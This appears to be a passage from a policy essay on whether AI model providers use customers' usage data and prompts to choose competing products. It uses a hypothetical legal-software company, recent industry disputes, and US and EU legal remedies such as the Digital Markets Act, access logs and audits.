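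Customers also take on the work of investigating flagged requests. If the system wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of Tarnfield's requests, somebody there would have to review 12 false alarms a day. Large banks already employ people cleared to read confidential material for this purpose. Tarnfield would have to hire or train such people and ask its clients to let them read the contracts.

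## Using knowledge of customer demand to choose products

A provider that stores none of Tarnfield's text still knows how fast Tarnfield is growing, because it bills Tarnfield for every token. If the provider launches its own contract-review product, it will compete with a customer whose growth it can watch.

Many companies compete with their customers or suppliers. Supermarkets sell their own brands next to the ones they stock, and Amazon competes with the merchants on its site. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) says this becomes a problem when a company supplies something its customers depend on and uses the same thing to compete with them. An AI provider in this position can cut off a competitor's access to its model or give it worse service. It also learns from what the competitor buys.

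The charge that providers exploit what they learn makes four claims:

1. The provider can see which uses of AI, and which of its customers, are growing.
2. Its competitors can't see this.
3. The provider uses this knowledge to choose its products.
4. This wrongs its customers or harms competition.

### What providers can see and competitors can't

*Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI sorted the messages by task and job title and matched them with the organisations' financial results. OpenAI has promised business customers that its models don't learn from their usage, but Chavez, who runs a company that sells privacy software, argues that OpenAI itself learns from it.

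Sellers always learn something about demand. The economist Arrow observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that anyone in business automatically picks up knowledge of their field that others can get only with special effort. An AI provider also learns about its customers' fields. A flour mill knows how much flour a bakery buys but not which cakes sell, while Tarnfield's provider can learn the equivalent of cake sales from labels on requests.

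It is less clear that competitors lack knowledge of customer demand, because outsiders have some data. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million consumers to study who pays for AI services. However, no independent source can confirm the AI companies' own usage reports, according to Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, quoted in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (Guo).

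Customers also publicize their own growth. The news site Semafor reports that the president of Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, announced a 14-fold rise in tokens over six months. Any competitor could therefore see that legal AI was growing fast, but it would find it much harder to learn that leases had grown from 5% to 30% of Tarnfield's requests. Providers' special knowledge is mostly about individual companies and narrow tasks, not whole industries.

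### Coding, law and design

The best-known case is in coding. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when many programmers were already using Microsoft's GitHub Copilot or Cursor, an editor that relied largely on Anthropic's models. By March 2026, the three companies together held more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares, according to CB Insights figures cited by Brookings. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Claude Code later overtook both rivals in revenue.

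Anthropic also decided in June 2025 to curtail the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), *AI providers have already used their control over access*. OpenAI had been about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Brookings adds that Anthropic was trying to sell Claude Code to the same customers as Windsurf. The episode shows that a provider can use access against a competitor, but not that Anthropic learned anything from Windsurf's traffic. Anthropic kept selling to Cursor, although Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products.

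In February 2026, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work as add-ons to Claude Cowork. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised services to lawyers and other professionals, fell sharply. Brookings considers the drop an overreaction, because most law firms will still want an outside supplier to check and monitor such software.

Anthropic's design product, Claude Design, led to a dispute with Figma. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners, then added so many features just before the release that the product competed with theirs. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive said that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid". The dispute is about knowledge from partnerships and board seats, which can reveal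 a company's plans in much more detail than API traffic.

The launches, the restriction on Windsurf and the dispute with Figma are well documented, but Brookings, The Decoder and Semafor offer no evidence that Anthropic used customer traffic to choose any of the products it launched.

### Whether traffic explains the choices

The simplest alternative explanation is that anyone could see these markets were attractive. Copilot and Cursor had shown that programmers would pay for AI, and Anthropic employs many programmers who could test a coding tool. Harvey had shown that lawyers would pay for AI too. Figma was a large, successful company long before Claude Design.

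Providers also had a financial reason to sell applications. As models become more alike, it gets harder to charge much for them, so providers look for other revenue to cover their spending on data centres. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that investors in AI infrastructure would need $650 billion in extra annual revenue to earn a 10% return. A company under that pressure would probably have entered coding and law even without studying its customers' traffic.

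A launch in an obvious market is weak evidence that a provider studies its customers' traffic, but an unexpected launch in a customer's small niche would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a provider has a 95% chance of launching a coding product if it studies traffic and a 90% chance if it uses only public information. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the provider studied traffic should raise that estimate to only 51% after a launch. If the product were just for commercial leases and the chances were 30% and 2%, the estimate should rise from 50% to 94%.

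A company could choose coding based on public information and still use customer traffic to decide which features to build first or when to launch. Dinneen and Vagle think the most vulnerable industries are those, such as software and law, where the information customers share is close to what they sell. These are also among the most visible markets, so it is hard to tell whether a provider entered them because of public information or customer traffic.

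Providers also learn openly from the engineers they send to work at customers' sites. Semafor comments that this kind of support can look a lot like reconnaissance. But knowing what customers want may not be enough to compete with them. Dinneen and Vagle accept that some of the necessary knowledge may be tacit, meaning that people gain it from experience and never write it down. For example, a provider couldn't learn from Tarnfield's prompts how its sales staff win over a cautious legal department.

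### A rumour about two mathematicians

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar accusation over a mathematical proof. On 8 September it announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. The model proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's Codex. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it had learned about from their work. He also raised concerns that their private Codex material might have contributed.

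OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that the project was prompted by a rumour, heard on 1 September, that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI set its new model to work on all the open Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumour was related to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It moved more agents to Navier–Stokes after the model solved an easier, related problem. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and produced it about 88 hours after the first agents started.

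OpenAI said that nobody had looked at specific user data, but at first it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's work had helped improve its models. The next day it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Chavez concludes that a hint about where others are looking can be almost as useful as what they find. In this case, though, the hint was vague, the proofs differ considerably, and OpenAI says its own intermediate result led it to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The case is better evidence that a provider may respond quickly to news of a user's progress than that it finds such news in its traffic. A count of Tarnfield's lease requests would be a much more precise hint than this rumour, and its use would be just as hard for outsiders to check.

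### Nadella's reverse information paradox

On 12 July 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox". He started from a problem with selling information that Arrow described in 1962. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a cheaper way to make glass. A buyer can't tell what the method is worth until the inventor reveals it, but then the buyer no longer needs to pay for it.

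According to Nadella, AI shifts the risk from the seller to the buyer. Tarnfield can't get good lease reviews without telling the model what to look for, and the better it wants the reviews to be, the more it has to reveal. It therefore gives the seller knowledge as well as money. Nadella calls this knowledge "exhaust", which includes prompts, the ways AI agents use tools and, above all, the corrections people make when a model is wrong. The seller learns more and more about the buyer, who finds out little about what the seller has learned.

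Patents partly solve Arrow's problem, because they let an inventor reveal an idea without losing the right to it. Nadella wants an equivalent for AI customers. He proposes a boundary around each company's data, tests and records, which nothing may cross "without consent", as the marketing news site PPC Land quotes him. Under his proposal, companies would write their own tests, train models inside the boundary, be able to replace any model they use, and keep the software that coordinates the work separate from the models.

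The comparison with Arrow only partly fits prompts and corrections. A buyer who has seen the glass method can use it freely unless a patent or contract prevents it. But Tarnfield's provider receives Tarnfield's prompts under a contract that treats them as confidential and bars training on them by default. Nadella's claim that models learn from every correction therefore contradicts what OpenAI and Anthropic promise their business customers.

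The paradox applies better to usage metadata. Tarnfield could keep its 60 checks on its own computers and send the model only simple questions, but it can't buy tokens without revealing how many it buys. It also can't know how much that information is worth to the provider, so it never learns the total value of what it gave for the tokens. But as PPC Land points out, Nadella doesn't measure how much value passes to providers or cite any research that does.

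Microsoft would benefit if companies followed this advice. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, notes that Microsoft sells the kind of cloud environment and coordinating software that Nadella recommends. Sofi, writing about a similar essay Nadella published in June, describes the strategy as making a product's complement cheaper. People buy models together with the computing power to run them. If models become interchangeable and cheap, customers have more to spend on cloud services such as Azure, which had revenue of more than $75 billion in Microsoft's 2025 financial year.

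Microsoft also has interests on the other side, including a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* points out that Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, is built to access a company's email, files and chats. And because Demirer and colleagues could study demand from Azure's records, Microsoft evidently has this kind of knowledge too. If Tarnfield moved its work to Azure, Microsoft could watch it grow. Sofi still thinks companies should make sure they can switch models, but he advises them to do the same for clouds.

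### Karp's accusation and Anthropic's reply

Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, made a blunter accusation on CNBC earlier the same month. He said business customers were "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value while AI companies got their intellectual property. He too has a commercial interest, because Palantir sells software that it says lets companies use any model without exposing their know-how.

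The Semafor article that reports Karp's remarks also quotes Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare. At an investors' event some weeks earlier, someone asked him why customers should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. He called it a fair question, because Anthropic both builds models and sells applications. "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor," he said, naming two coding companies that have continued to do well. He added that Anthropic wasn't trying to replace existing markets.

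Mohiuddin's reply is about the effects of competition, not the use of customer data. Cursor's survival or failure wouldn't show whether Anthropic had studied its traffic. A more direct answer would be a promise that the people who choose Anthropic's products can't see usage figures for individual customers.

Karp's warning about intellectual property also draws attention away from high-level usage data. The Information considers the use of that data the more realistic threat, and the contracts protect it less well than they protect prompts.

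### Whether customers or competition lose

A new competitor usually benefits buyers. If the provider launched a contract-review product, Tarnfield would lose sales, but law departments might get lower prices and better software. Dinneen and Vagle, among the strongest critics of the providers, accept that a provider's entry would probably increase competition in the customer's market.

Companies can also switch to another model if they distrust their provider. In its March 2026 article, Brookings judged the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally capable as a basis for coding tools. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of similar intelligence, and that the leading models changed often. Egan and colleagues found strong competitive pressure in consumer AI services, where only 20% to 45% of customers stayed for a year. That last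 result may not apply to a company like Tarnfield, which would have to test and rewrite years of prompts before switching.

The stronger argument for harm is that companies may never develop some products. Suppose Tarnfield could spend $1 million to find out whether shipping lawyers want AI to review ship charters. There is a 25% chance that they do. If so, Tarnfield would earn $6 million if no one copied it quickly, but only $2.4 million if its provider noticed the rising traffic and launched a rival product at once.

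| | Tarnfield's earnings if lawyers want the product | Expected earnings | Expected profit after the $1 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quick copy | $6 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Provider copies at once | $2.4 million | $0.6 million | −$0.4 million |

If Tarnfield expected the provider to copy its product, it wouldn't try to build one, and shipping lawyers might get neither Tarnfield's version nor the provider's. The fear of being copied could have this effect even if the provider never used Tarnfield's data.

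Arrow's paper supports both sides of this argument. He argued that society gains most from a useful discovery if everyone can use it, but that people invest too little in discoveries when others will take most of the benefit. Copying Tarnfield would therefore help lawyers who want a product that already exists and harm those who need one that nobody has tried. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly providers copy and how much they save by watching instead of experimenting. The sources on both sides include no measurements of either.

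The balance could change if one provider moved far ahead of the others. The Decoder reports that Quinn Slack, who runs the coding company Amp and is a longtime Anthropic customer, told The Information that a single winner could "push around and stomp their customers". Tarnfield would then be unable to buy an equally good model elsewhere, and its provider would see a larger share of the market's demand.

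### Four ways to choose a contract-review product

Suppose Tarnfield's provider launches a tool that reviews commercial leases. It could have based the decision on four kinds of information:

| Basis for the decision | What the provider knew | Who else could find out | Would the decision change without Tarnfield's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public market research | Companies spend heavily on lease review | Anyone | No |
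| Total legal traffic | Lease requests are rising across many customers | Other large providers, from their own traffic | Usually not |
| Tarnfield's volume | Tarnfield's lease requests have risen 18-fold | Almost nobody outside Tarnfield | Probably |
| Tarnfield's prompts | Tarnfield's 60 checks and its sequence of four requests | Almost nobody outside Tarnfield | The design would, and perhaps the decision |

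Tarnfield cannot reasonably complain about a new tool based on public research, even if the tool ruins its business. At the other extreme, a provider that copied the 60 checks would save itself a year by using work that Tarnfield had shared in confidence. That would be wrong even if the product failed and did not harm competition.

The cases in between are harder to judge. One useful test is whether the provider would have made the same decision if Tarnfield had bought its tokens from another provider. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, applied to a published result instead of a product decision.

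Suppose the provider launches products in areas where requests have grown by more than 30% in six months. Lease requests on its API rise from 100,000 a day to 180,000, and Tarnfield's rise from 2,000 to 36,000. Without Tarnfield, the total would have risen from 98,000 to 144,000, or 47%, so the provider would have launched its tool anyway. But if the total had risen only to 138,000, with the same growth from Tarnfield, overall growth would have been 38%, while requests from other customers would have grown by just 4%. The provider would then have launched the tool because of Tarnfield's growth, even if its managers had seen only the total.

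By this test, the provider starts to act wrongly when it uses its knowledge of one customer's growth to choose a product that competes with that customer. The best objection is that companies have long done this. A supermarket can see which brand of soup sells well and stock its own version nearby. Many shoppers welcome the lower price, and the soup company knew the risk when it agreed to supply the supermarket.

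The comparison is fair, but Tarnfield is in a weaker position than the soup company. It has to reveal its growth to buy something it can't easily do without, and it may not know that product managers look at the figures. A provider could partly answer the complaint by telling customers in advance that it uses their individual volumes to choose products. Tarnfield could then buy elsewhere or split its traffic between providers, if good alternatives existed. Without such a warning, using Tarnfield's volume against it is unfair, though much less unfair than copying its prompts.

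### What a ban on all four would cost

A ban on all four would stop providers from entering markets that any other company could enter, and would protect Tarnfield from the competitor best placed to offer its clients a cheaper product. Brookings opposes keeping AI developers out of applications altogether, because their skills can benefit customers, especially in coding.

Providers also use total traffic to set prices, plan how many computers they need and choose realistic tests. Tarnfield benefits from all of these.

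Even Tarnfield's own records have legitimate uses. The provider needs Tarnfield's token count to bill it and offer volume discounts, and a sudden jump in that count may be the first sign of a stolen key. Engineers may also need to read a prompt, with Tarnfield's permission, to find out why it fails. A rule that banned only the use of these records to choose or design competing products would still allow almost all of these uses.

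Such a rule would still leave some disputes about what counts as a competing product. Suppose Tarnfield and many other customers report that the model misreads scanned tables. The provider fixes the problem, and every legal software company on the API gets better results. Tarnfield loses the advantage of a workaround it had built, but it has little reason to complain, because the other customers' reports would have led to the same fix. Suppose the provider then adds a button to its chat app that highlights unusual clauses in any uploaded contract. A small company with one lease to check might no longer need Tarnfield's software, even though the provider never set out to sell a legal product. Dinneen and Vagle note that new features in products such as ChatGPT are already replacing start-ups.

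## Legal limits, internal separation and outside checks

European law bans some companies from using their business customers' data to compete with those customers. The ban applies only to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated, and these don't include the APIs that OpenAI and Anthropic run themselves. In the US, Tarnfield would have to rely on laws written for other problems.

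### When breaking a promise is illegal

The US Federal Trade Commission enforces laws against deceiving customers. In a January 2024 post, its staff warned that companies selling access to AI models could break these laws by secretly training on customers' data after promising not to. The warning covers promises made in terms of service, in promotional material or on online marketplaces. Quietly changing the terms to allow new uses can also be illegal.

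Leaving something out can be deceptive too. The FTC brought a case against a company that claimed to use facial recognition on people's photos only if they switched the feature on, without mentioning that this was true only in some places. Suppose Tarnfield's provider advertises that it never trains on business data, but doesn't disclose that it uses the same data to plan competing products. The FTC could argue that companies like Tarnfield would have bought elsewhere if they had known.

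The FTC has made companies delete models and algorithms that they developed with unlawfully obtained consumer data. Losing a model would hurt a provider far more than refunding a year's fees. But deletion is a better remedy for data misused in training than for data misused in product planning. If a provider had only used Tarnfield's growth figures to decide to launch a legal product, there might be no model to delete.

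The post is a staff warning and created no new rule. The agency would also have to learn of a breach before it could act.

### What US trade secret and competition law leave out

Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Tarnfield's list of 60 checks could qualify, and the confidentiality clause in its contract helps, because sharing a secret without such a clause can end its status as a trade secret. But the owner also has to identify the secret precisely. Dinneen and Vagle point out that a company can't just claim that its data contains a secret somewhere. Much of what a provider could learn from a million requests is hard to protect because it consists of ordinary facts that become valuable only in combination.

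If Tarnfield won, a court could order the provider to stop using the checks or delete its copies. If the provider had trained a model on the checks, removing them from the model would be much harder than deleting them from a database. Dinneen and Vagle think a court would be unlikely to order a whole model deleted over one customer's secret, though it could make the provider pay royalties.

US competition law mainly stops companies from shutting out rivals, not from exploiting customers. Before the provider launches a contract-review product, it doesn't compete with Tarnfield, so demanding Tarnfield's data is only hard bargaining. After the launch, the contract-review market has one more competitor, which the law usually treats as a benefit. Tarnfield would have a case only if the provider came dangerously close to monopolising that market.

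FTC staff take a somewhat broader view. They think a provider that takes competitively significant information from business customers may be using an unfair method of competition, which the agency can prosecute. However, their post cites no case where the agency has done so against an AI provider.

### What European data protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars it from later using the data in ways that are incompatible with them. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the original purpose, how it might affect the person, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards the company applies.

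If Tarnfield sends a lease that names a tenant, the provider is normally only a data processor, handling the tenant's details on Tarnfield's instructions. If the provider decides to train a model on the lease for its own benefit, under the GDPR it becomes the data controller for that use. It then needs its own legal justification and can't rely on Tarnfield's justification for having the lease reviewed.

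Counting leases is different because the GDPR generally treats statistical work as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. It also doesn't apply to anonymous data. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the tenant could object to the misuse of her details, but Tarnfield couldn't use it to stop its provider from studying the growth in its lease requests.

### The Amazon case

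The closest precedent concerns Amazon, which runs an online marketplace and also sells its own goods there. In July 2019, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Amazon's use of other sellers' non-public data. On 10 November 2020, it reached the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2022), it also found that Amazon had relied on sellers' data "to calibrate its retail decisions", which distorted competition.

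The Commission was concerned that sellers' data flowed into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business. Amazon could then concentrate on the products that were selling best and avoid some of the normal risks of retail. It could do this with sales figures alone, without knowing how a seller designed a product or found a supplier. Tarnfield's lease requests would be similarly useful to its provider.

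The Commission closed its investigation without ruling on whether Amazon had broken the law. Instead, on 20 December 2022, it made commitments that Amazon had offered legally binding. Amazon promised not to use non-public data from marketplace sellers in its retail business. The promise covers individual and aggregate data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission*. *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022), a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC, adds that the promise applies to Amazon's sales of other companies' brands as well as its own products.

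An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the commitments on data last five years. If Amazon breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without having to prove the original charge.

A similar case against an AI provider would be harder to bring, because the Commission would first have to show that the provider was dominant. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025 and OpenAI 27%, so either company's dominance would be open to dispute. A case could also take too long. The Amazon case took almost three and a half years, whereas Tarnfield's lease requests grew 18-fold in six months.

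### The matching rule for large platforms

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was meant to avoid such long cases. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, a month after sending Amazon its objections. Dinneen and Vagle say the DMA's rule on customer data codified Amazon's promise, but the EU adopted the law in September 2022, before that promise became binding.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they generate or provide through its platform. The ban covers aggregate data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from the business users' commercial activities. According to the law's explanatory notes, the ban can also cover anonymised data, and it applies to the whole company,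 not only the unit that competes with business users.

This wording settles several questions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts leave open. The table compares how the main laws would probably apply if Tarnfield's provider launched a rival product. The last column assumes the provider is a gatekeeper for the service Tarnfield uses.

| Information behind the product | US trade secret law | GDPR | Digital Markets Act |
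|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnfield's 60 checks | Probably protected | Not covered | Use banned |
| Tarnfield's growth in lease requests | Hard to protect | Not covered | Use banned |
| Total lease requests from all customers | Not Tarnfield's secret | Not covered if anonymous | Use banned |
| Published market research | Not protected | Not covered | Use allowed |

The DMA rule is stricter than a test of whether the provider would have made the same decision without Tarnfield as a customer. Even if lease requests were growing quickly across hundreds of customers, a gatekeeper couldn't use the total to choose a product that competed with those customers' products. But for cloud services, the explanatory notes allow gatekeepers to use aggregate data for supporting services, such as data analytics.

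### Which AI services the rule covers

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 services designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), none of them a stand-alone AI service. The law and economics centre ICLE explains that the DMA has no category for AI models, so it covers an AI service only if the service fits an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants. The Commission is considering whether some AI services are virtual assistants, and it already monitors AI features inside designated services.

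Designating a chatbot as a virtual assistant might not help Tarnfield. The designation would most clearly protect businesses that people reach through the chatbot, but Tarnfield buys a model through an API and sells its own software.

The EU's Digital Markets Act covers cloud services, and on 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated the first two, AWS and Microsoft Azure. They have six months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts their shares of the world market at about 28% and 21%. Neither had met the law's usual thresholds, which include numbers of users. Cloud companies mostly sell to businesses under large contracts, which makes individual users difficult to count, so the Commission relied on other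 evidence, including how hard it is for customers to switch.

Tarnfield's legal protection could now depend on how it buys a model. If it buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon probably can't use Tarnfield's request volumes to design a competing contract-review product from June 2027. This assumes that Bedrock counts as part of AWS or as a service provided together with it. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a policy paper from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, interprets the ban as covering usage patterns and API call logs. If Tarnfield buys the same model directly from Anthropic, the ban doesn't apply.

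It is too early to know how well this will work. A gatekeeper that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its global turnover. But few of the law's other duties suit cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law can regulate these services effectively.

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers ChatGPT's search function. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI therefore has to assess risks, arrange independent audits and provide access to data, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). These duties deal mainly with risks to the public and don't stop OpenAI from using business customers' data to compete with them.

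### The US rule for telephone companies

US telephone companies face a similar problem, because they can't connect or bill calls without learning whom their customers call and how much they use the service. A 1996 law lets them use this information to provide the service, send bills and prevent fraud, but requires the customer's approval for most other purposes.

The law also covers telephone companies that buy services from each other. A company that receives confidential information from another to provide a service may use the information only to provide that service, not for its own marketing. Tarnfield is in much the same position as the buyer, since it buys a service from a company that may compete for its clients.

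Local telephone companies must also offer aggregate customer data to other companies on reasonable and equal terms if they use it for other purposes. An AI provider under the same rule could still use the growth in legal requests to plan products, but Tarnfield and its competitors could ask for the same figures. That would remove much of the provider's advantage without preventing it from entering the market. Without a minimum group size or added noise, the published totals might reveal Tarnfield's own growth.

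Dinneen and Vagle suggest a similar duty for AI providers, which the telephone rules don't cover. Critics could reply that many telephone customers in 1996 had only one local company, while Tarnfield can switch models. A new law might also face a constitutional challenge. In 1999, a US appeals court rejected the original rules on customer approval because they restricted telephone companies' commercial speech.

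### Rules that call for monitoring

Other rules encourage providers to study how people use their models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to society, and to report serious incidents. In 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

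Under the code, developers monitor their models after release. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, providing incident report forms, paying people who find faults, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Developers can choose which methods to use, so the code doesn't require them to keep every customer's prompts.

The monitoring is meant to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. That is a good reason to let safety staff analyse some of Tarnfield's requests, but no reason to let product managers see how fast its lease business is growing. Because both groups may want the same data, rules on how each can use it matter more than a general rule on whether the provider can collect it.

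### Contracts that list permitted uses

Dinneen and Vagle propose that contracts list permitted uses and ban all others. Under such a contract, a provider could use Tarnfield's token count for billing and capacity planning, but not to decide which competing products to build.

The main drawback is that the provider would need permission for useful work nobody had foreseen. If engineers found they could detect stolen keys by comparing customers' schemas, the provider might have to change thousands of contracts before using the method. A broad permission for "security" would avoid this, but the provider could also interpret it too broadly.

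Small customers would struggle to negotiate such terms. A provider knows what all its customers have agreed to, while each customer knows only its own contract. Dinneen and Vagle propose letting companies share their negotiated data terms without risking an antitrust case, as a 1984 US law did for joint research.

Better wording would make it easier to prove that a known use broke the contract, but Tarnfield would probably still learn of a secret breach only from a whistleblower or an audit.

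### Separating safety and product staff

A provider could let its safety staff study flagged conversations and unusual techniques while preventing product staff from seeing the results. Investment banks use similar barriers to keep clients' confidential plans away from their traders. The barrier would have to cover labels and usage figures as well as the conversations themselves.

Internal separation would stop people from looking up figures collected for another purpose, which is the easiest form of misuse. But a senior executive who oversees both teams could still use what they know, and employees who move between teams can't forget what they learned in their old job.

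Complete separation would make products worse. If safety staff found that the model often misread scanned tables, product engineers would need to know. The safety team could describe the fault without passing on customer names, contracts or volumes. A third team could check each message, but that would slow urgent fixes.

A breach might leave traces in access records or internal messages. But if an executive mentioned Tarnfield's growth in a meeting, there might be no record of it.

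### Access logs

Access logs, like the ones Anthropic keeps for its retained safety data, are fairly cheap and discourage casual snooping, but they help only if someone checks them. Suppose employees make 10,000 data queries a day and an auditor reviews a random 1%. The auditor would have only about a 5% chance of catching a product manager who improperly looked up a customer's volume five times. An automated alert for such lookups by product staff would catch all five if they went through the logged system.

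The logs would also have to record why someone needed the data. An account manager might look up Tarnfield's token count to offer a discount, then tell a product team how Tarnfield is growing. The log would show only a legitimate query, because the misuse would happen afterwards.

### Independent audits

An auditor could compare access logs with product plans and interview the people who made the decisions. If the provider launched a lease-review tool, the auditor could check whether the team had used public research or had looked at Tarnfield's volume. The auditor could also test whether the barriers between teams worked.

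Audits cost money, take up employees' time and give another group access to sensitive data. Their reliability also depends on the auditor's independence, which is a particular concern if the provider chooses and pays the firm. Because the trustee in the Amazon case reports to the Commission, the trustee is in a stronger position than an auditor who reports only to the company.

Dinneen and Vagle note that the AI Act already makes developers document how they train general-purpose models. Those records could help an auditor discover whether a provider had trained on Tarnfield's prompts, but not whether a product manager had used Tarnfield's token counts, because that involves no training. An audit of product planning might prevent the provider from doing this again, but Tarnfield could already have lost its clients by then.

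### Neutrality rules

Ramzanali and Rajan propose that AI providers treat similar customers, and their own products, equally. A provider couldn't unreasonably charge Tarnfield more, slow its requests or cut off its access in order to favour the provider's own legal software. The proposal would have prevented Anthropic from restricting Windsurf's access to Claude.

They also provide sample text for a US law, including a ban on using non-public business information from another company's app to compete with it. The ban would fill one of the main gaps in US law, and Tarnfield wouldn't have to prove that its provider was a monopoly.

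Ramzanali and Rajan argue that competition between providers may not be enough to protect customers. Even if the leading model changes every few months, each leading provider may have enough power to exploit the companies that need its model. Small advantages could also grow quickly if models become good at improving themselves.

The draft would need more work. It defines a foundation model so broadly that it could include simple prediction software, and it sets no minimum size for the companies it covers. It also bans bundling a model with products the model doesn't need, which could prevent packages customers want. Providers would face disputes about which customers are similar, especially when computing power is scarce. The draft makes exceptions for security and illegal activity.

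Tarnfield could detect some breaches itself by sending identical requests through different accounts and comparing prices and response times. The ban on using its business information would be much harder to enforce, because the draft requires providers to publish their access, price and service policies but not how they use customer data internally.

### Statutory damages

Dinneen and Vagle suggest adding statutory damages against AI providers to state trade secret laws. The law sets the amount of these damages, so customers don't have to prove exactly how much they lost. Such damages could make misuse unprofitable even when contracts limit compensation.

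Suppose a provider gains $5 million by misusing data from 200 customers and has a 5% chance of getting caught. Damages would have to exceed $100 million, or $500,000 per customer, for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. At the same rate, a provider that accidentally showed product staff the usage figures of 10,000 customers could owe $5 billion. Lawmakers could avoid such large penalties for accidents by reserving the highest damages for deliberate misuse and setting much lower amounts for mistakes.

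Damages give customers and lawyers a reason to look for a breach. They would work best alongside logs and audits, which make discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery rose from 5% to 50%, damages of just over $10 million would be enough to deter a breach in the example.

### Who decides what the public learns

Providers also choose which findings from customer data to publish. Suppose a provider studies 20 occupations and finds that AI saves time in 12 of them. If it publishes only those 12 results, every figure may be correct, but readers will overestimate how widely AI saves time.

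In December 2025, *Wired* reported that four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked on the company's study of ChatGPT use, left in September. In a message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that the company should talk about difficult subjects but also build solutions, because it was responsible for bringing AI into the world. A spokesperson defended the economic research as rigorous and said it covered possible disruption as well as benefits. The dispute gives readers a reason to ask what OpenAI left out, but it doesn't show that any of its published figures are wrong. The company has also published findings that reflect badly on it, including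 its account of how GPT-4o came to flatter users.

Anthropic publishes data tables for its Economic Index, with figures for tasks and places. Outsiders can use them to repeat calculations, compare countries or test whether a conclusion depends on a few common tasks, but they can't check whether Claude labelled the original conversations correctly or find out what the excluded customers were doing.

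Public chat collections such as WildChat let researchers test similar labelling methods, but don't show how people use the latest products. Donated histories, like those Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, let researchers read the conversations and compare the results with OpenAI's figures. But people who agree to share their histories may use ChatGPT differently from those who refuse.

Providers could reduce selective publication by announcing their questions and methods in advance, then publishing the results whatever they find. OpenAI did this with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. Letting outsiders choose the questions also helps, as in Anthropic's pilot, although Anthropic still controlled what they received. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers may be able to obtain data about ChatGPT's search function even when OpenAI would rather not share it, but they have no equivalent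 right to data about the API traffic of companies like Tarnfield.
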